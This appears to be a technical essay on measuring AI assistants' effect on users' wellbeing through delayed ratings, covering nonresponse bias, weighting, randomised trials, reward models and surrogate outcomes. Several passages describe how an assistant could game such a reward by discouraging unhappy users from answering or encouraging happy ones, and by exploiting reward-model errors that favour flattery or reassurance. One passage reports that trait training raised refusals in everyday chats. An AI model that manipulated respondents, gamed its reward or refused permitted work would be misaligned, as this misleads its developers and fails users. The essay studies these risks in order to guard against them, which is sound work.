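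Surveys that contact people directly and send reminders get higher response rates. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) analysed an online survey in which Norway's statistics agency sent up to six reminders and offered some people a chance to win a prepaid card.

Experience-sampling studies report the highest response rates, but these usually count only people who have already agreed to take part. *Never miss a beep* (Reiter and Schoedel, 2023) cites Wrzus and Neubauer's meta-analysis *Ecological momentary assessment* (2022) for average rates of missed prompts between 10% and 30%. In *Understanding health behaviours in context*, a review of 633 studies, participants answered an average of 81% of prompts. In the studies of children and teenagers covered by *Readdressing the Ongoing Challenge of Missing Data in Youth Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Drexl, 2025), about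 67% of those invited agreed to take part, participants answered 72% of their prompts, and 97% stayed to the end. A study with the first two of these rates would collect only about 48% of the ratings it sought.

| Method | Source | Share who answered |
|---|---|---|
| One-tap question under a video | Li and colleagues | Under 2% of the times it appeared |
| Thumbs buttons in a coding assistant | *Reading Between the Lines* | 2% of conversations |
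| Survey at the end of a support chat | Park and colleagues | 16% of chats |
| Online survey with reminders | Dutz and colleagues | 47% of people invited |
| Repeated prompts to young volunteers | Drexl | 72% of prompts, among the 67% who agreed |

No published experiment seems to have varied the delay between a chat and its rating request, so it is uncertain how many responses are lost by waiting. The loss may be small among people who have committed to a study. About 95% of participants in Luettgau and colleagues' trial came back after two to three weeks, while only 16% of Samsung's customers answered on the spot. (We can calculate a response rate for Anthropic's follow-up survey of Claude users only if the company invited everyone from the first survey.) Delay probably loses the most responses when the request appears inside the app, because anyone who has stopped using the app will never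 see it, though a text message can still reach them.

Frequent requests also lower the response rate. Ottenstein and Werner's meta-analysis of 488 studies, *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies*, found that people answered a smaller share of prompts in studies with more prompts or more days. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) reports that weekly surveys for a news recommender got very low engagement, even though the team kept them short.

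Random timing slightly lowers the response rate. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, 626 people answered 63% of prompts overall. The odds of an answer were 21% lower for randomly timed prompts than for those that followed a period of sitting or walking, a gap of roughly five percentage points. That loss seems acceptable because random timing makes the prompts hard to predict.

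Paying people to respond helps. m-Path's *Predictors of response compliance in ESM / EMA research*, a summary on a survey-app company's blog, reports that compliance in Ottenstein and Werner's meta-analysis was 7% higher in studies that paid participants. The amount paid made no clear difference in the same meta-analysis, but researchers may pay more when a study is more demanding, which could hide a real effect.

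### The size of the bias

Let W be a user's wellbeing and ρ their response probability. Each user counts towards the observed mean in proportion to ρ, so

observed mean = average of (ρ × W) ÷ average of ρ.

The average of ρ × W equals the average of ρ times the average of W, plus their covariance, which is positive when happier people answer more often. Substituting this gives

observed mean − true mean = covariance of ρ and W ÷ average of ρ.

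Suppose a developer asks 1,000 users for a rating from 0 to 10.

| Group | Users | Wellbeing | Response probability | Ratings received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 500 | 8 | 30% | 150 |
| Unhappy | 500 | 4 | 10% | 50 |

The true mean is 6, but the 200 ratings average 7. The average of ρ × W is 1.4, and the product of the averages is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so the covariance is 0.2. Dividing by the average response probability, also 0.2, gives a bias of 1 point.

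The bias would stay at 1 point even if the developer asked a million users or both groups answered twice as often, because it depends on how much more often the happy users answer, relative to the average response rate.

Of the Samsung customers who gave a rating, 79.7% were neutral or positive. Park and colleagues trained a neural network on those customers' chats and estimated that only 45.5% of the silent customers would have given a neutral or positive rating. The network learned only from people who answered, so it could have missed differences between them and silent customers with similar chats. In other products, unhappy people may answer more. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of users' messages to a chatbot, and attributes this to satisfied people leaving without giving feedback.

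People's mood when they are prompted may also affect whether they respond. *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* gives the example of someone who ignores a prompt during an argument with their spouse. But *Uncovering the Missing Pieces* describes mixed evidence on whether people's feelings at one prompt predict whether they miss the next. A developer can't assume that its own users follow any of these patterns, and it can't tell which one they follow from the ratings alone.

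Differences in who answers can reverse a comparison. *Conclusions regarding cross-group differences in happiness depend on difficulty of reaching respondents* (2013) found that women were happier than men among easy-to-reach people, but less happy than men among hard-to-reach people. The ranking of two model variants could reverse in the same way if one of them changes who answers.

### Raising the reward by changing who answers

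A constant bias from missing ratings cancels out in comparisons, but training makes the bias unlikely to stay constant because it reinforces any behaviour that raises the observed mean, including behaviour that only changes who answers. Each case in the table starts from the same 1,000 users and changes one thing.

| Change | True mean | Observed mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 7.00 |
| Every unhappy user rises from 4 to 5 | 6.5 | 7.25 |
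| Unhappy users answer 5% of the time instead of 10% | 6.0 | 7.43 |
| Happy users answer 45% of the time instead of 30% | 6.0 | 7.27 |
| Unhappy users answer 20% of the time instead of 10% | 6.0 | 6.40 |

The reward rises more when half of the unhappy respondents stop answering than when every unhappy user becomes a full point happier. If an assistant wins back unhappy users' goodwill, so that they answer twice as often, its reward falls by 0.6 points.

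A separate channel prevents the assistant from blocking or answering a rating request, but the assistant can still affect how willing people are to respond. Being curt with people who complain might make them leave or ignore anything the company sends, and telling cheerful users how much their feedback matters might make them reply more often.

Some evidence suggests that bad experiences keep people away. Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, studied about 14,000 people using a smartphone voice assistant. Reviewers judged whether one randomly chosen reply to each person was helpful. After adjusting for differences such as the type of request and earlier activity, the team found that people who got an unhelpful reply were less likely to return. The gap peaked at 3.2 percentage points after about 24 hours and was no longer significant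 after about a week.

Xiu and colleagues also calculate how much this could bias a survey of active users. If 60% of all users are satisfied, and dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to return, the survey will show 68% satisfied. The gap they measured was only 3.2 points, which their formula translates into an error of about 0.8 points, although repeated bad experiences could add up to more. They recommend sampling from a full list of users, including inactive ones. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows in a theoretical model that such departures can also bias live tests of recommender systems.

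A developer can remove only part of the incentive by giving silence a score. If silence counts as a 4, the assistant gains nothing when a user who would have answered 4 stays silent, but it still gains by persuading happy users to reply. Training will also penalise any kind of conversation that people seldom rate. Meta's predictor of heart reactions sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a reply that turns them down. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of the training data, but this helped only marginally.

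Two variants can have equal response rates but different average ratings, because different people respond. Suppose half of users are happy and would give a rating of 8, and the other half are unhappy and would give a 4. If 30% of happy users and 10% of unhappy users respond under one variant, and 35% and 5% respond under the other, the overall response rate is 20% for both, but the observed mean rises from 7 to 7.5. A better check is to compare response rates separately among people who were happy and unhappy before they were assigned to a variant.

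### Payment and reminders

Payment and reminders reduce the bias only if the extra respondents make the sample more representative of all users. In the example, if a payment raises both groups' response probabilities by 20 percentage points, the observed mean falls to 6.5. If it raises only the happy users' probability, to 50%, the observed mean rises to 7.33.

The Norwegian survey shows that this can happen. In April 2020, the statistics agency invited a random sample of adults to answer questions about work during the Covid lockdown. It randomly assigned each person a 0%, 1%, 5%, 7% or 10% chance of winning a card worth about $110 if they took part. The response rate was 45.7% without the incentive and about 52% with a 7% or 10% chance of winning. The agency could also link everyone it invited, including those who didn't answer, to official records of earnings and employment.

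Better incentives raised the response rate but also increased the bias, because the people they drew in were even less like the non-participants than those who took part for less. Dutz and colleagues trace this to two groups of non-participants: people who saw the invitation and declined, and people who never saw it but might have answered if they had. Payment can persuade people who would have declined, and reminders can reach people who missed the invitation. The two groups differed from participants in opposite directions, so using only one of these methods may make the sample more lopsided. These results concern jobs and earnings, and wellbeing may follow a different pattern.

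### Weighting by response probability

A developer can also give more weight to ratings from people who seldom answer. If it knows each user's response probability, it can weight each rating by 1 divided by that probability. The 150 happy ratings then count as 150 ÷ 0.3 = 500 users and the 50 unhappy ratings as 50 ÷ 0.1 = 500, which restores the true mean of 6.

This weighting works if, among people with the same estimated probability of answering, wellbeing doesn't affect who answers. Statisticians call such data "missing at random", given what the developer has recorded about users. If the developer has recorded nothing that separates the two groups, it will estimate that everyone has a 20% chance of answering, and the weighted mean will still be 7.

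Adjusting for a trait that only partly predicts happiness can leave most of the bias in place. Suppose a recorded trait, such as how often someone uses the app, divides users into two equal halves. In one half 75% of users are happy, and in the other 25% are. The happier half answers 25% of the time with an average rating of 7.6, and the other half answers 15% of the time with an average of 6.0. Weighting the halves equally gives an average of 6.8, which removes only a fifth of the bias even though the trait sorts three quarters of users correctly.

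Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok uses such weights for surveys in its video feed. A separate model predicts whether a user will submit an answer, and one of its most important inputs is the number of surveys the user has submitted before. After TikTok launched the survey system, dislikes fell by 2.57% and reports of bad content by 1.75%. These results come from the whole system, so they don't show how much bias the weights removed. Reiter and Schoedel likewise found that past response rate was the best predictor of whether someone would answer a prompt, followed by context such as being at home or at work. Even a model that predicts response well can leave the bias in place, because people with identical records may differ in mood. In the Norwegian survey, weighting by recorded characteristics did little to reduce the bias, and some common methods made it worse.

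Weights can also become out of date during training. If the assistant halves the response rate of unhappy users from 10% to 5% while the developer still uses a weight based on 10%, the weighted mean rises from 6 to 6.67. The developer therefore has to re-estimate the response probabilities for every new variant. If unhappy users stop answering altogether, weighting cannot correct for their missing ratings.

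Clicks are harder to correct than numerical wellbeing ratings. A low rating is distinct from a missing one, but a missing click could mean either that the user disliked the reply or that they weren't inclined to click. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that a user copies a reply only if they like it and are also inclined to copy. They estimate both probabilities together, dividing unclicked replies among the possible combinations of liking and inclination. Their proof that the correction works assumes that these estimates are right, but a 30% copy rate for a certain kind of question could mean that users like 60% of the replies and copy half of those, or that they like 30% and copy them all. Wang and colleagues tested the method by hiding some of the labels in existing preference data, so their results show that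 it can correct simulated gaps.

### Varying the payment at random

If the developer randomly assigns users different payments for answering, the groups should have the same true wellbeing on average. A difference between their average ratings then suggests that the people who answer differ from those who don't. This assumes that the payment affects whether people answer but not what they answer. In Norway, survey answers matched official records about equally well at every incentive level. Payment may affect wellbeing ratings more, since it could cheer someone up.

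Suppose a payment raises the happy users' response probability from 30% to 40% and the unhappy users' from 10% to 30%. The observed mean falls from 7.0 to 6.3, which reveals the bias. The developer can also calculate that the extra respondents' average rating is 5.3. If it assumes that the remaining nonrespondents would give the same average rating, it will estimate an overall mean of 5.7, which is slightly too low but much closer to the true mean of 6 than the original 7.

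The test can also miss a bias completely. If the payment raises the two probabilities to 45% and 15%, both payment groups average 7, although the bias is still a full point. Dutz and colleagues therefore combine randomised incentives with the timing of reminders, and model people who decline separately from people who never see the invitation. Their estimates were closer to the official records than those from the older methods they tested. Their approach is worth adding to a wellbeing scheme, because randomising a payment the developer already intends to offer costs little.

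### Worst-case bounds

A developer that doesn't want to assume anything about silent users can calculate the mean twice, once as if they had all answered 0 and once as if they had all answered 10. If 20% of users respond and their mean rating is 7, the true mean could be anywhere from 1.4 to 9.4. The width of this range is 10 points times the share of users who didn't answer, so the range is narrow enough to be useful only when nearly everyone responds.

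Lee bounds give a narrower range for comparisons. If variant A has a 20% response rate and variant B has 22%, the developer discards the highest eleventh of B's ratings and compares the rest with A's, then repeats the comparison, discarding the lowest eleventh instead. The two results bound the difference in ratings among people who would answer whichever variant they used. The method assumes that switching variants never makes some people more likely to answer and others less likely. This assumption fails if an assistant encourages happy users to answer and discourages unhappy ones.

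*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) used Lee bounds in an online-platform experiment where the treatment affected who left. One outcome was time spent on the platform, which is zero for anyone who leaves. Wellbeing ratings have no such default value, so the developer has to keep asking people for ratings after they leave.

### A panel recruited before anyone is assigned a variant

A fixed panel is the best protection against gaming the reward through who answers. The developer recruits volunteers, records their wellbeing, and only then assigns them to variants at random, so the new variants can't affect who joins. The key holder contacts every member on the same schedule, including those who stop using the assistant, and pays them the same amount whatever rating they give.

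The panel still leaves out people who refuse to join, so its results apply to other users only if the assistant affects them much as it affects members. The panel also has to keep its members. Drexl found that more people dropped out of longer studies, and m-Path notes that participants often skip more prompts as a study goes on. But the developer can use members' earlier wellbeing records to check whether unhappy members are more likely to stop answering. In the example, if 95% of happy members and 85% of unhappy members answer, the observed mean is 6.1 and the worst-case range is 5.5 to 6.5.

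A small sample in which nearly everyone answers can give a more accurate estimate of how users are doing overall than a large sample with many missing answers. With the response probabilities in the example, an estimate from 200,000 pop-up ratings would still be off by one point. An estimate from five randomly chosen users who all answered would typically be off by 0.9 points.

The larger sample is better for comparing variants, as long as its bias is the same for each one. It can detect a difference of 0.1 points, which takes about 6,300 ratings per variant, while a panel with 1,000 answers per variant can reliably detect only differences of about 0.25 points or more. The panel would still be large enough to expose the assistant that gained 0.43 points by keeping unhappy users from answering, because the gain would appear in the large sample but not in the panel. A developer that trains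 on widely collected ratings should therefore keep a panel of roughly this size for evaluation and leave its ratings out of training, so that the assistant isn't rewarded for manipulating them.

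## Tracing a late rating back to what the assistant did

Even if every user answered, a late rating would tell developers little about any particular conversation. Suppose a user rates their life 7 out of 10 after a month in which they had twenty chats with the assistant, changed jobs and made up with a sister. The developer wants to know which replies to encourage, but can learn hardly anything about that from the 7. Asking late and through a separate channel makes a rating harder to game, but also harder to trace to its causes. Developers can recover some of this information, mostly by randomising what the assistant does and comparing large groups of users.

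### One chat among twenty

It helps to measure ratings in units of the spread that ordinary life gives them, so that everything apart from the chats has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose each of the twenty chats has its own independent effect, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Independent variances add, so

variance of the rating = 1² + 20 × 0.05² = 1.05.

One chat contributes 0.0025 to the variance in the rating, about 0.24% of the total, and all twenty together contribute 4.8%. On the earlier 0-to-10 scale, where one standard deviation is 2 points, a typical chat shifts the rating by about 0.1 points and the rest of life shifts it by about 2.

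If the developer picks one chat from each of two users, the chat from the user with the higher rating will be the better one 51.6% of the time, barely above chance. If the developer compares whole months of chats instead, the user with the higher rating will have had the better set 57% of the time.

Even evidence this weak becomes useful when averaged over many users, if the errors are random. They often aren't, because people choose what to discuss. Someone going through a divorce will have sad chats and give low ratings whatever the assistant writes. Even after averaging a million ratings from ordinary use, a developer might wrongly conclude that assistants should avoid discussing divorce.

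### Conversation, month or model variant

A habit is much easier to trace than a single reply because its effects add up. Suppose the assistant sometimes ends its advice by suggesting that the user talk the matter over with a friend, and each suggestion raises a later rating by 0.005 standard deviations. The effect of one suggestion is too small to detect, but twenty raise the rating by 0.1 standard deviations. The developer can randomise the habit at three levels, and the number of ratings needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level depends heavily on which level it chooses.

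| Level | How the developer assigns the habit | Ratings needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | In one chat per user, for half of the users | 1,256,000 |
| User over a month | By a coin toss in each of the twenty chats | 62,800 |
| Model variant | In all twenty chats for half of the users, in none for the rest | 3,140 |

Researchers who design health apps call the coin-toss design a micro-randomised trial. By chance, the assistant uses the habit seven times with some users and thirteen times with others, and the analysis relates that count to the rating. This design needs twenty times as many ratings as a comparison of variants, but it can also show when the habit helps, for instance after bad news but not during a coding task. The developer can test several habits at once by tossing a separate coin for each. However, every user gets a mixture of responses with and without the habit,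 so the trial can miss effects that need constant exposure, such as the desire for AI companionship that developed over a month of daily chats but not after a single one.

Anthropic's matched survey compared users' months without randomisation. This costs less than randomising, but it can't separate the assistant's effect on people from differences in how they use it.

Comparing variants doesn't show which of the differences between them affected the ratings. A new release, for example, may change the assistant's tone, memory and knowledge together. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the warmth of a single model. They randomised the topic and the model's memory of earlier chats separately, so each participant contributed to three comparisons. This kind of factorial design lets a developer test five on-off features with as many ratings as it would need for one, as long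 as the features don't strongly alter each other's effects.

### How many ratings a comparison of variants needs

Let d be the true difference between two variants, in standard deviations. With n ratings in each group, the standard error of the measured difference is √(2/n). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, d has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which gives

n = 2 × 2.80² ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ d² per group.

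| Difference, d | Points on a scale from 0 to 10 | Ratings per variant | Invitations per variant if 10% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 390 | 3,900 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1,570 | 15,700 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 6,280 | 62,800 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 39,000 | 390,000 |

The bottom rows are probably the realistic ones. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, an app designed to improve students' wellbeing. Compared with the control group, students who were offered the app became slightly less lonely (β = −0.03) and felt a slightly stronger sense of belonging (β = 0.04). These coefficients are not exactly the d in the formula, but they suggest that even an app designed for wellbeing can have very small effects. Even the large differences in warmth that Kirk and colleagues tested had no discernible effect on emotional health. Two ordinary releases of a general assistant could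 easily differ by 0.02 or less.

Sending 390,000 invitations per variant is feasible for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but not for a small one. Asking everyone for a rating before assigning them to variants reduces the number of later ratings needed. If the earlier and later ratings correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier one removes 49% of the variance, which cuts the ratings needed per variant from 39,000 to about 20,000. However, extra ratings don't reduce bias from who answers.

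### Two weeks without AI

Random assignment can identify the cause of an effect, as in the trial in which Zhao and colleagues took AI away from ChatGPT users. A two-week break, enforced by a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services, reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with a one-day break. The researchers didn't have to trace this effect through anyone's chats, because only chance had separated the groups beforehand.

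The estimates are shaky, though. The team had planned for effects of at least 0.3, and small trials that find a significant effect tend to overstate it. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, whose members could earn a bonus of $80 instead of about $6. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they gave extra weight to people who resembled the dropouts. Among those who finished, 19% of the two-week group had used AI during the break, which would make the measured effect smaller than that of a complete break. The two-week group was still less lonely two weeks after the break, but this may be partly because its members were still using AI less than the other group. They said they were, although the usage logs that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

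The results depended heavily on which questions the researchers asked. Participants in the two-week group met more people in person (0.18) and felt more supported (0.10), but neither their mood nor their general psychological wellbeing changed significantly. If the researchers had asked only one general wellbeing question, they could easily have concluded that nothing had happened. Feelings of competence and autonomy were higher only at the later follow-up (0.18 each), so the timing of the questions mattered too.

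A trainer can learn from this trial that heavy everyday use of AI may harm people's social lives, but not which replies cause the harm. Since some participants turned to other people for help during the break, a developer could build a variant that sometimes points out that a colleague would know the answer, and compare it with the ordinary assistant. If the variant had a fifth of the break's effect on loneliness, d would be 0.02, and the comparison would need 39,000 ratings of each assistant.

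### Predicting a late rating from a transcript

Training needs a score for each of millions of replies, but comparing variants gives only a single number. The usual way to get a score for each reply is to fit a reward model to the late ratings.

Even a model that predicted the exact effect of each chat would explain only 0.24% of the variance in ratings in the earlier example, and a real model has to estimate those effects from noisy ratings. Fitting a linear model with k weights to N ratings adds random error to its predictions, with a variance of about k × 1.05 ÷ N. With 100 weights, it would take 42,000 rated conversations to reduce this variance to 0.0025, the variance of the chats' true effects. A reward model built on a language model has far more weights, but they already encode a lot of relevant knowledge, so this figure is only a rough guide.

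In practice, a reward model could predict ratings much better than this for the wrong reason, because transcripts are full of clues about how a person's life is going. Assistants congratulate people who have just been promoted, and newly promoted people tend to give high ratings. The reward model may therefore score congratulations highly, and an assistant trained on those scores will congratulate people who have nothing to celebrate. Subtracting the user's previous rating helps only partly, because the promotion may have come since then. A micro-randomised trial removes the problem for the behaviours it randomises, since congratulations offered at random no longer signal good news. A modest set of randomised conversations may therefore be more useful than a huge set of ordinary ones.

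The developer could instead compare whole trajectories, the most expensive of the options that Anderson and colleagues describe. A common way to fit such a model is to give each conversation a score, add up the scores for each user, and set

chance that trajectory A ends better than B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(total for A − total for B)).

The developer then doesn't have to decide in advance which chat deserves the credit, and can use the 4.8% of variance that all the chats account for together instead of the 0.24% that one accounts for. Comparing two months from the same person's life also removes stable differences between people. But the model still has to divide each total among the chats, and it will favour whatever good months have in common, including promotions.

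When a model forecasts the user's rating before it arrives, Anderson and colleagues recommend potential-based shaping, which rewards the assistant for each rise in the forecast and penalizes it for each fall. Suppose the forecast starts at 6.0 and rises to 6.4 after a flattering reply, and the user eventually gives a 6.1. The assistant gains 0.4 for the reply and loses 0.3 when the rating arrives. The total of 0.1 is the actual rating minus the opening forecast, so the assistant gains nothing by inflating the forecast along the way. But most users never give a rating, and if the developer uses the last forecast instead, the assistant keeps the whole 0.4.

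### How gaming returns through the model's errors

The delay keeps leftover mood out of the ratings, but during training a reward model scores the assistant immediately, and it makes mistakes. Meta's chatbot, for example, learned to say goodbye because its reward model scored goodbyes too highly.

Suppose training could give the assistant any of sixteen styles. Their true effects on later ratings have a standard deviation of 0.02, and the reward model misjudges each style by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.04. The share of any predicted advantage that is real is then, on average,

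0.02² ÷ (0.02² + 0.04²) = 20%.

The style with the highest score will look 0.079 better than average but will be only 0.016 better. The other four fifths of its apparent advantage is error, because choosing the highest score favors styles whose scores are too high. Training explores far more than sixteen styles, and some errors are systematic. If the reward model gives reassurance a bonus of 0.05 when it actually does slight harm, further training will produce more and more reassurance, and real ratings will fall even as predicted ratings rise.

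New ratings can reveal an inflated prediction. The developer assigns some users to the newly trained variant and others to the old one, asks them all for ratings after the usual delay, and compares the measured difference with the predicted one. In the example, about 3,900 ratings per variant would be enough to show that the gain fell well short of the predicted 0.079, but showing that there was any gain would take 63,000 per variant.

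The developer can then add some of the fresh ratings to the reward model's data and refit it, keeping the rest aside to test the next version. The delay limits how often the developer can do this. With a three-day wait and a week to collect answers, the newest ratings describe the assistant as it was ten days earlier. If training has continued, the assistant may already be exploiting errors in the reward model that no rating could yet have revealed. It is therefore safer to limit how much the assistant can change between refits, for example with a heavier penalty on its distance from the last tested version.

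### Early outcomes as stand-ins for late ones

Economists and doctors often replace a distant outcome with something they can measure sooner, as when a cancer trial tracks the size of tumours instead of waiting to count deaths. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes into one forecast. Their method needs two sets of data. In an experiment, researchers know who received which treatment and how they were doing early on. In a separate set of records, they know people's early and late outcomes but not their treatment. From those records they calculate

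surrogate index = average late outcome of people with the same early outcomes and background.

The estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between the two experimental groups. In the simplest, linear case, it can be calculated by multiplying the effect on each early outcome by that outcome's weight in predicting the late outcome, then adding the products.

The estimate is right under three assumptions. First, no hidden factor can influence who gets the treatment, which randomisation ensures. Second, the treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early outcomes that researchers measured, a condition called surrogacy. Third, the early outcomes must predict the late one in the same way in both sets of data.

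Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment at four sites in California. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and, at the other three sites, the information on who had received training. Using the first six quarters of data, they came close to the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. The direct estimate would need about 2.4 times as many participants to be that precise. The index is more precise because it leaves out later changes in employment unrelated to the training.

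A developer could forecast people's life evaluation after six months from their mood and contact with friends after two weeks. Suppose a new variant raises mood by 0.04 and contact by 0.02, and the forecast gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.5. The forecast effect is 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.022. If the variant also makes people dependent in a way that neither measure detects, and this lowers their life evaluation by 0.05 by the sixth month, the true effect is 0.022 − 0.05 = −0.028. Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox.

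Hidden common causes can also distort the weights. A cheerful temperament raises both early mood and later life evaluation, so mood gets too much weight and the index overstates the effect of improving mood. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how this can produce the paradox even when the treatment works entirely through the early outcomes. Its example is a change that increases short-term engagement but reduces long-term retention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops an alternative for this kind of unobserved confounding.

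Technology companies have the most practical experience with surrogates. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. At Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that a shorter cycle is worth the loss in reliability because it lets a company run more experiments.

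This is less reassuring for wellbeing than it sounds. The platforms were mostly using early engagement or revenue to predict later engagement or revenue. And the exceptions that participants listed included changes to the quality of content, which seem the closest match to flattery:

- Facebook removed quality checks, including one against clickbait, from the ranking of a random group's feed. After a month the group was more active by most measures, and after two years it was less active.
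- YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of the comparison group.

The workshop's strongest advice was to run at least a few long experiments, because nobody can validate a surrogate without them. A developer can also learn the weights from past experiments instead of ordinary records, which avoids most of the confounding but introduces another bias. If chance puts unusually cheerful people in one group, its early and late ratings will both be high, and the two will seem linked even if the treatment did nothing. The developer can remove this false link by splitting each experiment's participants at random and taking early results from one half and late results from the other.

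Some evidence suggests that a surrogate index can guide decisions directly. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to learn a targeting policy that would raise a company's revenue over 18 months. From the second month on, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on the actual 18-month figures. A policy optimised for revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing approach.

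Training an assistant on an index is riskier, because training searches beyond the past data for ways to raise the early outcomes. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described how a company might find that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then send everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity would rise, but it would no longer predict day-60 activity. If two-week mood became the target, an assistant could likewise learn to raise it in ways that have never been followed by a better life.

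### Late feedback with no label

*Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies an abstract version of the attribution problem. A learner chooses one of K actions in each round. Each reward arrives after a random delay, and the learner sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round, not which actions produced them.

Their solution is to change actions rarely. The learner repeats each action for a long stretch, averages the rewards that arrive, and drops any action that falls clearly behind the best. It then repeats the remaining actions for longer stretches. If the average delay is three days and a stretch lasts sixty days, only about 5% of the feedback in that stretch belongs to the previous action. Between phases, the learner ignores feedback for a "bridge period" so that late rewards don't carry over into the next comparison.

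Pike-Burke and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action. When delays have a known and not too large upper limit, regret over T rounds is at most of the order of

√(K × T × log K) + K × average delay.

A learner told which action earned each reward would have nearly the same guarantee. Because the delay term doesn't grow with T, its share of the regret shrinks over time. The learner does need the average delay or a bound on it, which a developer who sets the delay would know.

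This is encouraging for a developer with five variants, but not for one hoping to credit individual replies, because K would then be the number of possible replies. The guarantee also depends on the learner controlling when it uses each action. Pike-Burke and colleagues call the attribution problem "hopeless" for a passive learner that has no further information about how the feedback arose, which is roughly the position of a developer with only old ratings. They also assume that an action's average reward stays the same whatever came before it, which isn't true when actions have a lasting influence. If one variant makes people dependent, the next variant will start with dependent users, and a bridge period of a few weeks may not be long enough.

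Unlike the learner in the theory, a developer can run all its variants at the same time on different users. It can still use the theory's main idea by keeping each user on one variant for months and excluding the ratings that arrive soon after a switch.

### Rewarding the assistant or choosing between finished versions

A developer can use late ratings as a reward during training, or it can train several variants some other way and use the ratings to pick one. Picking takes fewer ratings than the sample-size table lists, because the developer doesn't have to prove that the winner is better. Suppose it has five variants whose true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, and it collects 2,000 ratings for each. A test comparing two variants that differ by 0.02 would have only about a 10% chance of reaching significance. Yet choosing the variant with the highest average rating would gain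 0.016 on average, two thirds of what a perfect choice would gain.

Picking is also harder to game. Each variant is complete before anyone rates it, so training can't have exploited the errors in those ratings. The developer compares only five variants, whereas reinforcement learning explores millions of replies and drifts towards whichever ones the reward model overrates. A variant that makes users dependent may still win if dependence raises ratings, and dozens of rounds of picking amount to slow training. But each round is a randomised experiment, so the developer has a chance to notice these problems.

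Using ratings as a reward could produce behaviours that none of the variants has, which picking between variants can't do. Picking also yields only one decision after months of waiting, while a good reward model could improve every reply. To do that, the model would have to accurately estimate effects that account for a fraction of a percent of the variance.

Developers may be able to compare variants using old logs instead of running a new trial. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, tried this with a health coach whose underlying language model they left unchanged. They estimated how users would have rated it under different rules for when to use tools such as web search. They gave more weight to logged turns that a new rule would have made more likely, and corrected for missing ratings. Always using a tool scored best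 on average, but it lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations among people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. The pilot had only seven users and 280 rated turns, so these results are weak evidence, but a developer should still check whether the variant with the best average rating lowers satisfaction for some groups of users.

Ozolcer and Bae treated each turn separately and didn't claim to measure long-term value. For late ratings, the method quickly becomes unreliable because the weights multiply across chats. If the old assistant showed a habit in half of its chats and the new one would show it in 80%, 100,000 logged ratings that each covered twenty chats would carry about as much information as 200 new ones.

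Because the signal is so faint, late ratings seem better suited to choosing between finished variants than to rewarding replies. A developer could reconsider once a reward model has correctly predicted the measured differences between several randomised variants that it wasn't used to train.

The training itself then needs another source of reward, and OpenAI has tested one that uses no user ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose fifteen traits, including honesty, openness to correction and protecting people's agency. A language model wrote realistic conversations that test these traits in twelve fields, such as health and law, along with criteria for a good response to each conversation. The team then used these conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning. The criteria apply directly to the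 reply, so there is no late outcome to trace.

The resulting model beat one trained with the same amount of computing on 44 of 53 other evaluations and did significantly worse on three. On a test of how well models handle emotional reliance, it scored 1.00 compared with 0.83. When the team used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model didn't improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations they checked, so the gains came from the criteria, not the conversations. However, training on the criteria also raised refusals in everyday chats from 1.5% to 2.7%.

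An assistant can learn to game written criteria too, and these evaluations cover what the model writes, not how users' lives went afterwards. A developer could measure how the trait training affects users' lives by randomly assigning them the trait-trained or ordinary version and asking for late ratings. The developer could also test a reward model by checking whether it predicts the difference between the two versions' ratings before they come in.

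## A complete scheme with numbers, and tests for gaming

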